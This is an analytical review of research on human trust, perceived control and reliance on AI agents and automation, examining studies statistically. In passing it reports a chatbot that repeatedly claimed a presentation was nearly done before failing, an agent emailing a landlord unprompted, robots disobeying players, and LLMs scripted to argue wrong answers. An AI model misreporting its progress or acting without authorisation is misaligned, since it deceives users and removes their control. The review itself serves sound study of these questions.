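In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) studied seventeen US Army aviators who repeatedly had to decide whether to hand tasks over to automation. Each aviator did four simulator trials of about five minutes, tracking a target, managing resources, monitoring systems and handling communications all at once. They could switch on automation for any task at any time, and a prompt suggested it when their performance dropped. The automation was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two. The aviators filled in a questionnaire about their general tendency to trust automation before the first trial, and the TIAS after every trial.

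Neither questionnaire predicted how long they left the automation on, whether they switched it on themselves, or whether they followed the prompts. The task predicted much more. Each task came up 68 times (17 people, four trials), and the aviators chose to automate it this often:

| Task | Times automated by choice |
|---|---|
| Resource management | 59 of 68 (87%) |
| Tracking | 51 of 68 (75%) |
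| Communications | 25 of 68 (37%) |
| System monitoring | 24 of 68 (35%) |

They were also more likely to follow a prompt when they felt their workload was high.

Ranes and colleagues call this a "belief-behavior gap", but the study is too small to show that trust has no effect. With 17 people, a simple correlation must reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant, so a study this size would usually miss a correlation of 0.15, or even 0.3. The aviators also used the automation about equally whether it was 70% or 90% reliable. If that difference in reliability didn't affect how much they used it, a trust rating that partly reflects reliability was unlikely to predict their use. The effect of the task is much more convincing because it was large enough to detect even in this sample.

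### From one rating to the next decision

Most of these studies compare people after the work is done. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, instead asked for a trust rating after every decision and looked at what people did on the next one. Participants each worked through 30 problems in the usual two steps, answering alone and then again after seeing the AI's answer and stated confidence. After each problem, they learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI to help with the task from 0 to 10.

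Thirty people answered science questions with a simulated AI whose stated confidence matched its accuracy, and another 30 used an overconfident one. Twenty doctors chose among four possible diagnoses with the well-calibrated AI. Everyone earned ten cents for each correct final answer, so following bad advice cost them a little money. The analysis covers problems on which the participant and the AI initially disagreed.

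People switched to the AI's answer more often when their last trust rating was higher, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.95 in the three groups. When they trusted the AI more, they also accepted its wrong advice more often (correlations of 0.50 to 0.78) and rejected its correct advice less often (−0.74 to −0.90). Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% when it was higher.

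The correlation of 0.95 is compatible with Patton's 0.15 because the two describe different things. Srinivasan and Thomason put all the decisions from a group into bins by trust rating, calculated the switch rate in each bin, and correlated trust with switch rate across the bins. Averaging within a bin removes nearly all the variation between individual decisions. Suppose the chance of switching rises steadily from 20% at a trust of 0 to 70% at a trust of 10, with equally many decisions at each rating. The correlation across the 11 bins is then 1, while the correlation between trust and single decisions is only about 0.32. The correlation with single decisions shows how well a rating predicts what somebody will do next.

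The bins also combine decisions from different people. Someone who always distrusts AI contributes most of her decisions to the low bins, while an enthusiast contributes to the high ones. The correlations therefore don't show whether the pattern comes from differences between people, changes within them, or both.

There are also two reasons to doubt that trust itself caused people's decisions. Participants had just learned whether the AI was right, which could have influenced the rating and the next decision separately. Giving a rating could also have made people act in line with it. To test the effect of asking, Srinivasan and Thomason included a group that never rated trust. This group switched 49.9% of the time, compared with 48.6% for people who gave ratings. Asking evidently didn't change how much people relied on the AI overall, but it could still have made each person's decisions more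 consistent with the rating they had just given.

Estimating people's trust ratings from the record of a session was harder. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five methods, such as using how often the AI had recently been right. The best method's estimates correlated at 0.51 with the ratings people gave, and none of the methods was good at identifying moments of very high or very low trust.

### The same person, trusting more than usual

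Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026), in *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, did separate the two correlations. They showed 56 students at the Politecnico di Milano, mostly computer scientists and engineers, seven short videos with a question about each. After seeing what they took to be an AI's answer, the students rated their trust from 0 to 4. They then chose what they would do on a similar task in future: reject the AI's help, use it but check the result, or delegate fully.

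Chiatti and colleagues isolated changes within a person by subtracting each student's average trust rating from their individual ratings. When a student's rating was one point above their own average, the odds of choosing to hand over more were 15 times as high (95% confidence interval 7 to 31), which would raise a 20% chance to 79%. Students with higher average trust also chose to hand over more, so in this study the correlation was positive both within and between students. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), on how people judge financial advice from AI, also reports a link between trust and reliance within participants, with a standardised weight of 0.53.

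Yet the students rarely chose to delegate fully, even at high trust. The table shows how often each combination occurred in the 392 trials.

| Trust rating | Reject | Use and check | Delegate fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 30 | 20 | 1 |
| 2 | 56 | 64 | 2 |
| 3 | 26 | 109 | 18 |
| 4 | 0 | 37 | 27 |

Students chose to delegate fully 48 times, and in 45 of those cases they rated their trust at 3 or 4. But 79% of the trials with trust that high ended in checking or rejection, and even at the top rating most students wanted to check. High trust was therefore nearly necessary for full delegation in this study but far from sufficient, which an average correlation does not show.

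The choice was also imaginary. No student handed anything over, and choosing to check took no effort. Students gave the rating and made the choice moments apart, so some of the strong link between them may come from a wish to answer consistently, as it may when the TIAS predicts intentions reported on the same form. Meta-analyses can also rely on what people say they would do. In *The Role of Trust and Attitudes In the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence*, Samaniego Cho, Hainselin and colleagues (2026) combined 40 studies and found that trust and attitudes predicted the intention to use AI, which leaves open whether people go on to use it.

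One result suggests that something other than trust influences delegation. The odds of a stronger choice rose by about 22% with each successive video, although trust didn't rise over the session. The students may have become used to the AI or grown tired.

### Relying on what one doesn't trust

Some people say they use AI even though they don't fully trust it. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight computer science graduate students as the students compared human and AI explanations of electrical engineering. The students trusted teaching assistants and instructors more than the AI, but they avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent and used the AI despite their doubts. One student found the AI "terrible at math" but said that at 2 a.m. it was "my only option."

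In this qualitative study, the students described their own reliance. Eight interviews can show that the pattern exists and suggest reasons for it, but not how common it is. Pal and colleagues conclude that trust depends on judgements of competence while reliance depends on social factors. But reliance also depends on judgements of competence, because a student who thought the AI's answers were worthless would have no reason to ask it, even at 2 a.m.

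*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and visits to their homes and offices. "Agency" here means a person's ability to shape their own life, a much broader idea than the sense of agency that psychologists measure with a key press and a tone. Participants often credited AI with increasing their agency, for example by helping them write better emails at work or understand a child's diagnosis. Those who felt such gains mostly kept using the chatbot after it made mistakes, even serious ones.

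A business owner called Rhonda (a pseudonym) kept using a chatbot after it failed to build a presentation for investors. It had told her several times that the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it because she felt it had helped her in more important ways, including with leaving a religious cult. A medical student who had received a false figure in investing advice laughed it off, saying his trust couldn't be broken because he had never had any.

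Beacock and colleagues conclude that perceived gains in agency explain continued use better than traditional ideas of trust do. Their interviews make this plausible, but the researchers did not measure both and compare how well each predicted use. They also recruited only daily chatbot users, so the sample excluded anyone who had stopped after a bad mistake, the people whose behaviour trust would explain best. Most of the researchers worked at Google or the firm Gemic. Google sells a chatbot, so it has an interest in the finding that frequent use makes people feel more capable.

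Mistakes don't always lower trust. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, using largely open questions about false statements by chatbots. Of those who used chatbots, 49% said such errors had left their trust unchanged, 20% reported a slight loss and 31% a large one. Some had never trusted chatbots much, and one respondent used a chatbot only to shorten or rearrange their own texts, where a false statement is easy to notice.

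### What surveys of use and comfort compare

Large surveys can make the gap between trust and behaviour look bigger than it is when their questions about trust and use concern different tasks. Suppose a survey finds that 70% of people use an agent every week and 50% would be uncomfortable letting it pay with their card. At least 20% of respondents must then be in both groups. They may be acting on the trust they report, for example by using the agent to compare flights and then paying themselves, even if a headline describes them as using agents they don't trust. For a fair comparison, researchers would need to find out whether people who are uncomfortable with an agent paying have let one pay.

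Relying on AI output is easily confused with trusting it. Ryser and colleagues cite a study by the accounting and consulting firm KPMG and the University of Melbourne, which found that 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying it. A few paragraphs later, they describe the same 66% as people who "trust" the output without checking it. But an employee who skips the check may trust the output, be in a hurry, or not care whether it is right. Ryser and colleagues also cite a survey by EY, a competitor of KPMG, in which fewer than a third of users regularly verified what AI gave them. Both firms sell advice on how to use AI safely, so they benefit commercially from findings that staff use it carelessly. The numbers may still be right, but this commercial interest is a reason to check the exact wording of the questions.

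### Explanations for the gap

There is good evidence that a person's opinion of automation in general is a poor guide to what she will do with one system on one task. In *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), people's general propensity to trust correlated at only 0.22 with their trust in the AI they were using, and did not correlate significantly with their reliance on it. The aviators' general trust didn't predict their behaviour either. Srinivasan and Thomason found a much clearer pattern when they asked about help on the task at hand, although their method also favoured large correlations. Mayer and colleagues' follow-up question, "trust them to do what?", is therefore useful for anyone writing a questionnaire.

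Measurement error must also explain part of the gap. Random error weakens a correlation in a predictable way:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the trust score × reliability of the behaviour score)

Reliability is the share of a score's variance that isn't random error. If both scores have a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.3 will appear as 0.15. Single trust ratings may well be that noisy. The TIAS is less noisy, with an alpha of about 0.94, so in studies that use it, behaviour is more likely to be the noisier measure. Whether someone takes one piece of advice about one fictional patient is a very rough measure of how much they rely on AI. But random error can't fully explain a weak correlation, because both scores would need a reliability of 0.15 to turn a perfect correlation into 0.15, and scores that unreliable would be nearly useless.

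The effort of checking affects people with both high and low trust. In a further experiment by Srinivasan and Thomason, people with a trust rating above 8 had to wait ten seconds after seeing the AI's advice before giving a final answer. They then relied on it more appropriately, although they had received no new information, so some of their earlier reliance must have come from haste as well as trust. For people with low trust, the AI instead appeared to be "thinking" for ten seconds before it gave its advice, and they rejected good advice about as often as before. A written explanation of the AI's answer did help them, presumably because it gave them something to judge. One participant in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* described checking because of distrust: "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

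The evidence for convenience and a lack of alternatives is weaker but consistent. The students turned to AI at hours when nobody else was available, and the aviators automated the tasks that needed constant attention. The evidence lacks an experiment that gives people a trusted human adviser who is as quick, private and free as the AI. If people then relied on the adviser they trusted more, convenience would be the main explanation. If they still chose the AI, they would probably be getting something from it that trust questionnaires don't measure.

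Social desirability, the wish to make a good impression, could widen the gap between reported trust and behaviour or hide it. Scepticism about AI sounds sensible, so people may understate their trust. They may also understate their use, like the German lawyer in Beacock and colleagues' study who feared that using AI would make her look lazy. But when people report both trust and use in the same questionnaire, their answers tend to agree. In *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, trust correlated at 0.44 with how often people said they used generative AI, about three times Patton's average for observed behaviour. The comparison is rough, because frequency of use differs from accepting advice and the systems differ too, but it is a reason for caution about studies that rely on self-reports for both trust and use.

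Preferences also don't always affect behaviour when money is at stake. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) found, according to its full title, that neither AI nor human advice changed what people did when there was an incentive. People can like an adviser and find it honest but still think its advice isn't worth acting on.

### When acting against one's trust is reasonable

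Trust is a matter of degree, but sending an email without reading it is a yes-or-no decision. Where someone draws the line should depend on the stakes. If checking would catch every error, it makes sense to leave the agent unchecked when

(1 − *p*) × *L* < *c*

where *p* is the user's estimate of the chance that the agent gets it right, *L* is what an error would cost her, and *c* is the cost of checking, including her time. Two invented cases show what follows.

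| | Paying the rent | Sorting newsletters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the agent gets it right (*p*) | 95% | 60% |
| Cost of an error (*L*) | £1,000 | £1 |
| Expected loss without a check | £50 | £0.40 |
| Cost of checking (*c*) | £2 | £2 |
| Sensible choice | Check | Leave it alone |

The user trusts the agent far more with the rent, but the rent is the task she should check. A researcher who correlated her trust with unchecked delegation across these tasks would find a negative correlation, even though she is acting rationally. Some of Ryser and colleagues' participants described doing roughly this, relying on chatbots for everyday questions and much less for important decisions. The students in Milan who trusted the AI and still wanted to check it may have reasoned the same way.

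A gap between reported trust and action is irrational when a person's action conflicts with their own estimates of the risk, the stakes and the effort. Rhonda needed the presentation for an important meeting, and asking to see the first few slides would have taken a minute, so taking the chatbot's word and waiting for the finished version was probably a mistake even by her own standards. Continuing to use it for low-stakes tasks afterwards was not a mistake. The students who trusted their instructors but didn't ask them are a less obvious case. Embarrassment is a good reason not to ask, so their choice was reasonable if they judged that risk correctly. If the instructors wouldn't have thought less of them, the students overestimated the risk, but their choice was still consistent with their estimate.

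Acting on one's trust can also be a mistake. The doctors who accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses when their trust was high acted consistently with their ratings, but patients in a real clinic would have been worse off. Even a perfect correlation between stated trust and behaviour would therefore not show that people rely on AI appropriately, unless their trust also matched how often the AI was right.

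A user may get no chance to act on her trust when an agent acts without being asked. The tenant's agent emailed her landlord before she knew about the email, so her not reading it first doesn't show whether she trusted the agent to write it. To judge her trust from her behaviour, a researcher would have to look at what she did afterwards, such as whether she changed the agent's settings or gave it another message to send.

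## Does more control over an agent make users feel in control and trust it more?

More control over an agent doesn't reliably make people trust it more, and it doesn't always make them feel more in control. In experiments that let only some people approve, edit or override an agent's actions, the groups usually trusted the agent about equally. The clearest exception is an agent that asked for permission only before revealing something private.

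The expectation that control builds trust comes partly from research on forecasting algorithms. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. How much they could adjust made little difference. If agents worked the same way, a tenant might accept an agent that writes to her landlord as long as she could change a word or two. But choosing to use an algorithm is a form of reliance, so it is only indirect evidence of trust or perceived control. The finding also may not apply to agents, because they act rather than only give advice.

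### Three agents in a group chat

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea in their group-chat experiment, where an agent spoke for each user. The participants, all in the United States, spent 12 to 15 minutes on the study, including the questionnaires. They first wrote down some ordinary facts about themselves and three that the other people in the chat shouldn't learn, such as a struggle to pay off credit card debt. The agent then represented them in a weekly meeting with two colleagues or in a discussion with an aunt and a cousin about a family trip. Software played the other characters, following a script that gave the agent openings to reveal the private facts. For example, when the aunt asked whether everyone could stretch their budget for an expensive flat, an agent that knew about the debt might mention it.

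The agent wrote five messages, and each participant had one of three versions:

- The always-ask agent showed every message to the user, who could edit it before approving it.
- The ask-on-risk agent sent messages by itself, but stopped for approval when a separate AI model detected private information.
- The never-ask agent sent everything, and the user could only watch.

The agents also differed in what they could read: everything the participant had written, everything except the private facts, or nothing. This made nine groups of 50 people.

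When the agent could read everything, people with the ask-on-risk version rated their control 0.48 points higher (on a five-point scale) and their trust 0.49 points higher (on a seven-point scale) than people with the always-ask version. Based on the spread of the ratings, these are effect sizes (*d*) of about 0.44 and 0.36, between small and medium. Trust in the never-ask agent was 0.09 points lower than in the always-ask agent. This difference is not significant, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.53 to 0.36, so trust could still be half a point lower.

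The reduction in risk from asking depended on what the agent could read. The table compares each of the other two agents with an always-ask agent that had the same access, using values calculated from Zhang and colleagues' regression coefficients.

| What the agent could read | Trust: ask-on-risk | Trust: never-ask | Privacy concern: ask-on-risk | Privacy concern: never-ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
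| Everything | +0.49 | −0.09 | −0.79 | −0.23 |
| Everything except private facts | −0.23 | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.36 |
| Nothing | −0.10 | −0.32 | +1.03 | +0.63 |

The ask-on-risk agent had no advantage in trust when it couldn't read the private facts, probably because it then had nothing to ask about. Zhang and colleagues' counts of the detector's alerts imply that there were none for the 100 people whose ask-on-risk agent couldn't read these facts, so it must have behaved exactly like the never-ask agent. This conflicts with their statement that everyone with an ask-on-risk agent received at least one request for approval. When the agent could read nothing, people worried more about privacy with either of these versions than with the one that showed them every message.

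Asking less often therefore increased trust only when the agent still stopped before revealing private information. Zhang and colleagues suggest that constant requests tire people and push responsibility onto them. Fatigue is an unlikely explanation here because the always-ask agent made only five requests, though it can explain why developers approve commands by habit in long coding sessions. The warning about private information can't explain the difference either, since it was the same for all three agents. Perhaps people were impressed that the ask-on-risk agent could handle the harmless messages alone and still stop at the risky ones.

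Zhang and colleagues also conclude that the ask-on-risk agent made people better at noticing leaks. When the agent could read everything, its messages always contained at least one private fact. Of the 50 people who used each agent, 34 noticed a leak with the ask-on-risk agent, 31 with the always-ask agent and 29 with the never-ask agent. A difference of three people could easily be due to chance. Slightly fewer people removed a private fact with the ask-on-risk agent (28) than with the always-ask agent (30).

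The detector also missed some private facts, so for 21 of the 50 people with the ask-on-risk agent, the agent sent at least one message containing a private fact without asking first. People with the always-ask agent could still catch such a fact because they saw every message before it was sent. People therefore felt more in control with the ask-on-risk agent even though it gave them less actual control.

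Across all three agents, people whose private facts the detector missed trusted the agent 0.58 points less than people whose facts it caught. It isn't clear why, because they were no more likely to report that the agent had used sensitive information. The errors also weren't random, since some facts are harder to detect than others, and the people who wrote them may have differed in other ways.

### Does feeling in control explain the trust?

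Zhang and colleagues argue that the ask-on-risk agent raised trust by making people feel more in control. They tested this with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect runs through an intermediate variable, called a mediator. The calculation has three steps:

1. Estimate how much the agent changed the mediator. Perceived control was 0.48 points higher with the ask-on-risk agent.
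2. Estimate how much trust rises with each extra point of perceived control, holding the version of the agent and the other mediators constant. It rose by 0.42 points.
3. Multiply the two: 0.48 × 0.42 = 0.20.

By this calculation, perceived control accounts for 0.20 of the 0.49-point difference in trust, or about two-fifths. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.01 to 0.39, so the true contribution could be anywhere from almost nothing to most of the difference.

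Zhang and colleagues conclude that the agent affected trust only through perceived control, but their results for perceived usefulness are too similar to rule it out as a mediator. Both had an estimated contribution of 0.20. The interval for perceived control just excludes zero, while the interval for perceived usefulness, from −0.01 to 0.42, just includes it.

A more serious problem is that the second step, from perceived control to trust, shows only an association. Zhang and colleagues assigned the agents at random, so the 0.48-point difference in perceived control is an effect of the agent, but they did not randomly assign how much control people felt. The 0.42 comes from comparing people's answers about control with their answers about trust, both given in the same questionnaire after the chat.

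Feeling in control may well make people trust an agent more. But trust may also make people feel in control, because a user who trusts the agent has less reason to worry about what it does with her information. Or the agent may impress her by stopping just before it mentions her debt, which leads her to rate everything about it more highly. Each of these would make ratings of control and trust rise together, and the mediation analysis can't distinguish between these explanations. Zhang and colleagues' model fits the data almost perfectly, but it has so few constraints that it could hardly have fitted badly. A model in which trust increases perceived control might fit just as well.

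Asking about control before trust wouldn't solve the problem, because people may already trust the agent when they answer the first question. A better test would change only perceived control. For example, every user could have a button that cancels an email up to a minute after the agent sends it, but the experimenter would tell only half of them about it. If the users who knew about the button trusted the agent more, even in a session where nobody needed it, that would be much stronger evidence that perceived control increases trust.

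### Confirming a single action

*Balancing automation and control* (Hennekeuser, Vaziri and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler task, in which employees in Germany used a chatbot to request a business trip from Hamburg to Munich. One version filed the request as soon as it had enough details. The other repeated the details and filed only after the user confirmed them. Participants then rated their trust and autonomy, and how transparent, easy to use and useful the chatbot was. One autonomy item, "I could control how the tasks were done", is close to perceived control but is more about the user's way of working than about the agent. The analysis covers 462 people, although the abstract gives 451.

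Tested together, the five ratings differed significantly between the versions, but only just (*p* = 0.047, where the usual threshold is 0.05). None differed significantly on its own, and after correction for multiple tests, the *p*-values for trust and autonomy were both 1.00. Hennekeuser and colleagues still conclude that asking for confirmation affects the experience as a whole. That may be true, but a joint test doesn't show which version people liked better, so it gives designers little guidance.

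A medium or large effect on trust is unlikely, at least for this task, because a study this large would probably have detected one. With about 230 people in each group, a single comparison has an 80% chance of detecting an effect size of about 0.26, before correcting for multiple comparisons. However, more people failed to finish the study in the automatic group (135) than in the confirmation group (107), so the automatic group's ratings may leave out some of its least satisfied users.

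The task also gave people little reason to care about confirmation. They played an invented employee planning an imaginary trip, so a wrong date wouldn't have affected them. More importantly, they had already decided that the chatbot should act when they asked it to file the request, and confirmation only let them check the details. The tenant never made that decision about the email to her landlord. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much asking first matters when the user hasn't authorised the action.

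### Editing the plan and supervising the work

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) gave users much more to do than confirm one request. They cite the earlier research on adjustable algorithms to argue that people will work with imperfect AI on risky tasks only if they can change its results and so feel in control. Their GPT-3.5 agent wrote a step-by-step plan for an everyday task, then carried it out one action at a time in a simulation.

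The 248 participants each did six tasks. Some could edit the plan, some could step in while the agent carried it out, some could do both, and some could do neither. Those who could step in approved each action, gave the agent feedback or chose a different action themselves. After each task, all participants said whether they trusted the plan and the way the agent carried it out. At the end, they filled in Körber's TiA questionnaire.

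Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 edited at least one, and of the 124 who could step in, 114 changed at least one action. Yet neither kind of involvement significantly affected trust as measured by the TiA. He and colleagues chose the sample size to detect a medium effect, so they could have missed a small one.

Involvement didn't make trust better calibrated either. He and colleagues counted a person's trust in a plan as calibrated if she trusted a perfect plan or distrusted a flawed one. On average, trust was calibrated about half the time in all four groups. Someone who trusted all six of the agent's original plans without reading them would also have been right half the time, because three of the plans were flawed.

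| Task | Agent's original plan | Calibrated trust in the plan, lowest and highest group | Correct results, no involvement | Correct results, involved in both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 11–27% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay off a credit card | Flawed | 11–21% | 78% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 3–10% | 44% | 52% |
| Set alarms | Correct | 80–97% | 95% | 82% |
| Book flights | Correct | 82–90% | 98% | 90% |
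| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 75–85% | 6% | 22% |

Most people trusted the flawed plans even when they could edit them, and He and colleagues think this is because the plans looked plausible. The currency plan, for example, put two transactions into one step. The agent could take only one action per step, so it skipped one of the transactions unless the user split the step in two.

Control improved the results when users could spot what was wrong. For example, the agent often chose an itinerary for Japan that didn't match the request, and more people got a correct result when they could step in. But some people spoiled good plans by editing them. The alarm plan started with a perfect quality score of 5, which fell to an average of 4.3 in the group that could edit plans but couldn't step in later. Over all six tasks, 54% of results were correct when users had no involvement and 56% when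 they could both edit the plan and step in later, not a significant difference.

Editing the agent's plans also increased mental demand and frustration, and stepping in while it carried them out took more effort. People who could edit plans were less confident in the planning, and people who could step in were less confident in how the agent carried out the plan. Control may draw users' attention to what can go wrong while also reassuring them that they can fix it, and these effects could cancel out, leaving trust unchanged. The study by He and colleagues didn't measure how much control people felt they had, so its data can't show whether this happened.

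### Trusting a robot that disobeys

Control and trust can also change in opposite directions. *The Influence of Robot Autonomy on Sense of Control and Trust* (Woźniak, De Tommaso and colleagues, 2026) reports four online experiments with a game in which people chose a box for a robot to collect, and each box was worth a certain number of points. Some robots could disobey. A helpful robot disobeyed to get the player a better result, while a same-outcome robot disobeyed but got the same result. The researchers then measured trust with a trust game. In the usual version, a player risks money or points in the hope that the partner will give some back.

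People generally trusted the helpful robot more than the same-outcome robot, except when it was unreliable at preventing losses. Yet they felt less in control with the helpful robot in the first two experiments, though more in control with it in the other two.

The reversal probably has to do with which other robots people met. The first two experiments also included a robot that always obeyed and one that acted at random, and the last two didn't. A robot that overrules the player takes away some control compared with an obedient one, even if it does so for the player's benefit. Without that comparison, players may have thought more about whether they got the points they wanted. A rating of control may therefore depend on what else the person has just used.

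*Robot autonomy in human-robot interaction*, an overview of this research, summarises the game with four types of robot. People felt less in control when a robot acted more independently, but their trust depended on what the robot did when acting independently. The overview also describes a follow-up in which people remotely operated a real humanoid robot. Giving the robot more autonomy made the work more efficient, but the operators felt less responsible for the outcome.

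Woźniak and colleagues also report that trust was unrelated to perceived control, which is a little too strong. Their *Supplementary Materials S3* list 14 correlations between the two, one for each robot in each experiment. They range from −0.06 to 0.46, with an average of 0.16, and 11 are positive. Only two are significant, but judging by the *p*-values, each experiment had only about 40 people, so a correlation had to reach about 0.31 to be significant. The results are therefore compatible with a weak positive link, about as strong as the one Patton found between trust ratings and reliance. Both significant correlations are for the same-outcome robot. Perhaps control matters more for trust when a robot's disobedience brings no benefit, but this needs testing on new data.

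Differences in measurement may explain why the link between control and trust was clearer in the group-chat experiment. Participants in that experiment answered questions about both on the same form, and all the questions were about an agent that might reveal secrets. Woźniak and colleagues compared ratings of control with choices in a game, so a general liking for the robot or a habit of giving high ratings would affect the correlation less.

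Trust also changed little in an experiment with a physical robot. In *Effects of Perceived Robot Autonomy and Personal Differences on Trust*, Fallahi, Holthaus and colleagues (2026) had people interact with one of two versions of Pepper, a humanoid robot, that differed in how autonomous the robot seemed. The version affected how sincere people thought the robot was, but had no significant effect on the other dimensions of trust.

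People may mind an agent's independence less if they decided beforehand how it should behave. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, participants rated household robots at four levels of autonomy. Their sense of agency depended mainly on whether the robot acted autonomously and whether a third party helped to program or operate it. Participants still felt a strong sense of agency when users programmed the robot themselves, even though it acted on its own. But they more strongly preferred robots that gave them control when the job was risky, such as preparing a snack for a child with allergies. This suggests that an email agent should let users write their own rules for routine messages and ask them about sensitive ones. But such rules might make users feel that the agent's work is their own without making them feel able to stop it.

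### Can one session change perceived control?

People can feel more in control of one agent than of another after a single session, so perceived control is not a fixed trait. Zhang and colleagues found a difference between groups after less than 15 minutes. Le and colleagues compared the same people across conditions and found that they felt less in control when a computer partner could also act.

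It is less clear whether a person's perceived control changes as she gets to know one agent. Zhang and colleagues asked about control only once, after the chat. Before the chat, participants read what their agent could do and what control they would have, and confirmed that they understood. The groups may therefore have differed in how in control they felt before the agent sent its first message. In the invented examples below, the ask-on-risk group always ends half a point higher, much as in the real experiment.

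| What happened | Always-ask agent: before and after the chat | Ask-on-risk agent: before and after the chat |
|---|---|---|
| Using the agent created the difference | 3.2 → 3.2 | 3.2 → 3.7 |
| The description created the difference | 3.2 → 3.2 | 3.7 → 3.7 |
| Both agents were a disappointment | 3.9 → 3.2 | 3.9 → 3.7 |

Ratings taken only at the end can't show whether the ask-on-risk agent made users feel more in control than before, or whether both agents disappointed them and this one reduced their perceived control less. Hennekeuser and colleagues also collected ratings only once, after the task, and acknowledge that they can't show how perceptions change over time.

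Measuring the same person repeatedly would also make changes easier to detect. In the last two robot experiments, people's ratings of control over different robots correlated at between 0.48 and 0.88, so someone who felt in control of one robot usually felt in control of the others. These large differences between people make an agent's effect harder to detect when comparing two groups, but comparing each person's ratings before and after use removes most of them. If those ratings correlated at 0.8, a before-and-after study would need only about a tenth as many people as a two-group study to detect a difference of the same size.

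He et al. could have tested whether people felt less in control after the agent made a mistake and more in control after they corrected one. Each person did six tasks in random order and was asked about confidence each time, so one more question per task would have been enough.

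## How much does trust move within one session?

Trust in an AI system can change within minutes, and it changes most when people find out whether the system was right. Without that information, people follow an adviser that is always wrong about as often as one that is always right, and their trust ratings usually change by less than a point on a seven-point scale. Ratings can also drop for one task and recover on the next, which may only reflect a difference between the tasks rather than a change in trust.

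### Five conversations with one adviser

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, report four experiments on what people learn about an adviser over five short conversations. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and said how confident they were in each answer. One question asked which would be smoother, a billiard ball or a model of the Earth shrunk to the same size. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again.

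The adviser was usually an LLM that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong. In the first four conversations it was always right, right half the time, or never right. In the fifth it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how many people switched to its answer. Some participants saw the correct answer after every conversation, while others never did.

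The table shows the share of people who switched to the LLM's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment and final question | Feedback? | Always right before | Half right before | Never right before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: one they were unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: one they were unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: one they had right and were sure about | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
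| 3: one they had right and were sure about | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4: one they were sure about, right or wrong | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

Experiment 3 is the best test of feedback because it randomly assigned 420 people to receive feedback or not, and to have conversations or read one-line hints. Among those who had conversations and received feedback, 67% followed the adviser that had been right and 21% followed the one that had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which do not differ significantly.

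The final question in Experiment 3 was the one each person had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. So 67% of the people whose adviser had a perfect record let it talk them out of a correct answer. Learning from feedback how often the adviser was right didn't help them notice when it was wrong.

People without feedback resisted some false claims. In the first four conversations of Experiment 2, those who disagreed with the adviser switched to its answer 83% of the time if it was always right and 53% if it was always wrong. Yet by the fifth conversation, the two groups followed the adviser equally often. Jones and colleagues suggest that people can be confident enough to keep their own answer but not enough to conclude that the adviser is unreliable.

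Users of AI agents often lack feedback too. If a tenant's agent cites the wrong clause of her lease when asking for a boiler repair, she may never find out, because the landlord may fix the boiler anyway.

### Does reliance only fall?

Jones and colleagues conclude that people's reliance on LLMs starts high and falls when they see evidence of error. In the first conversation of Experiment 4, when the LLM had no track record, 83% of people who disagreed with it switched to its answer. The figure was 90% after four correct answers, which is not a significant rise, and 55% when the LLM had been right only half the time. People in Experiment 2, who got no feedback, relied on the adviser nearly as much as those in Experiment 1 who had seen it proved right four times.

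This conclusion is sound for the fall in reliance but too strong about the lack of a rise. A rate of 83% can rise by only 17 points, so a good record had little room to help. The comparison also favours the first conversation, because the always-right adviser was defending a true answer then but did so only half the time in the last conversation. Jones and colleagues therefore made a second comparison, using people whose adviser was equally likely to be right or wrong in the first conversation. By that measure, reliance rose from 74% to 90% with a good record. The rise was significant, but the researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance, and the rise was no longer significant when they used everyone's first conversation and adjusted for whether the adviser was right.

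Experiment 3 gives stronger evidence of a rise, because reliance without feedback was well below its maximum. Feedback raised reliance on the always-right adviser by 29 points, from 38% to 67%, and lowered reliance on the always-wrong one by 27 points, from 48% to 21%. Jones and colleagues don't test the gain separately, but with about 50 people in each group, chance would seldom produce a difference that large. When people are sure of their own answer, an adviser's confirmed successes seem to affect their reliance about as much as its confirmed errors do.

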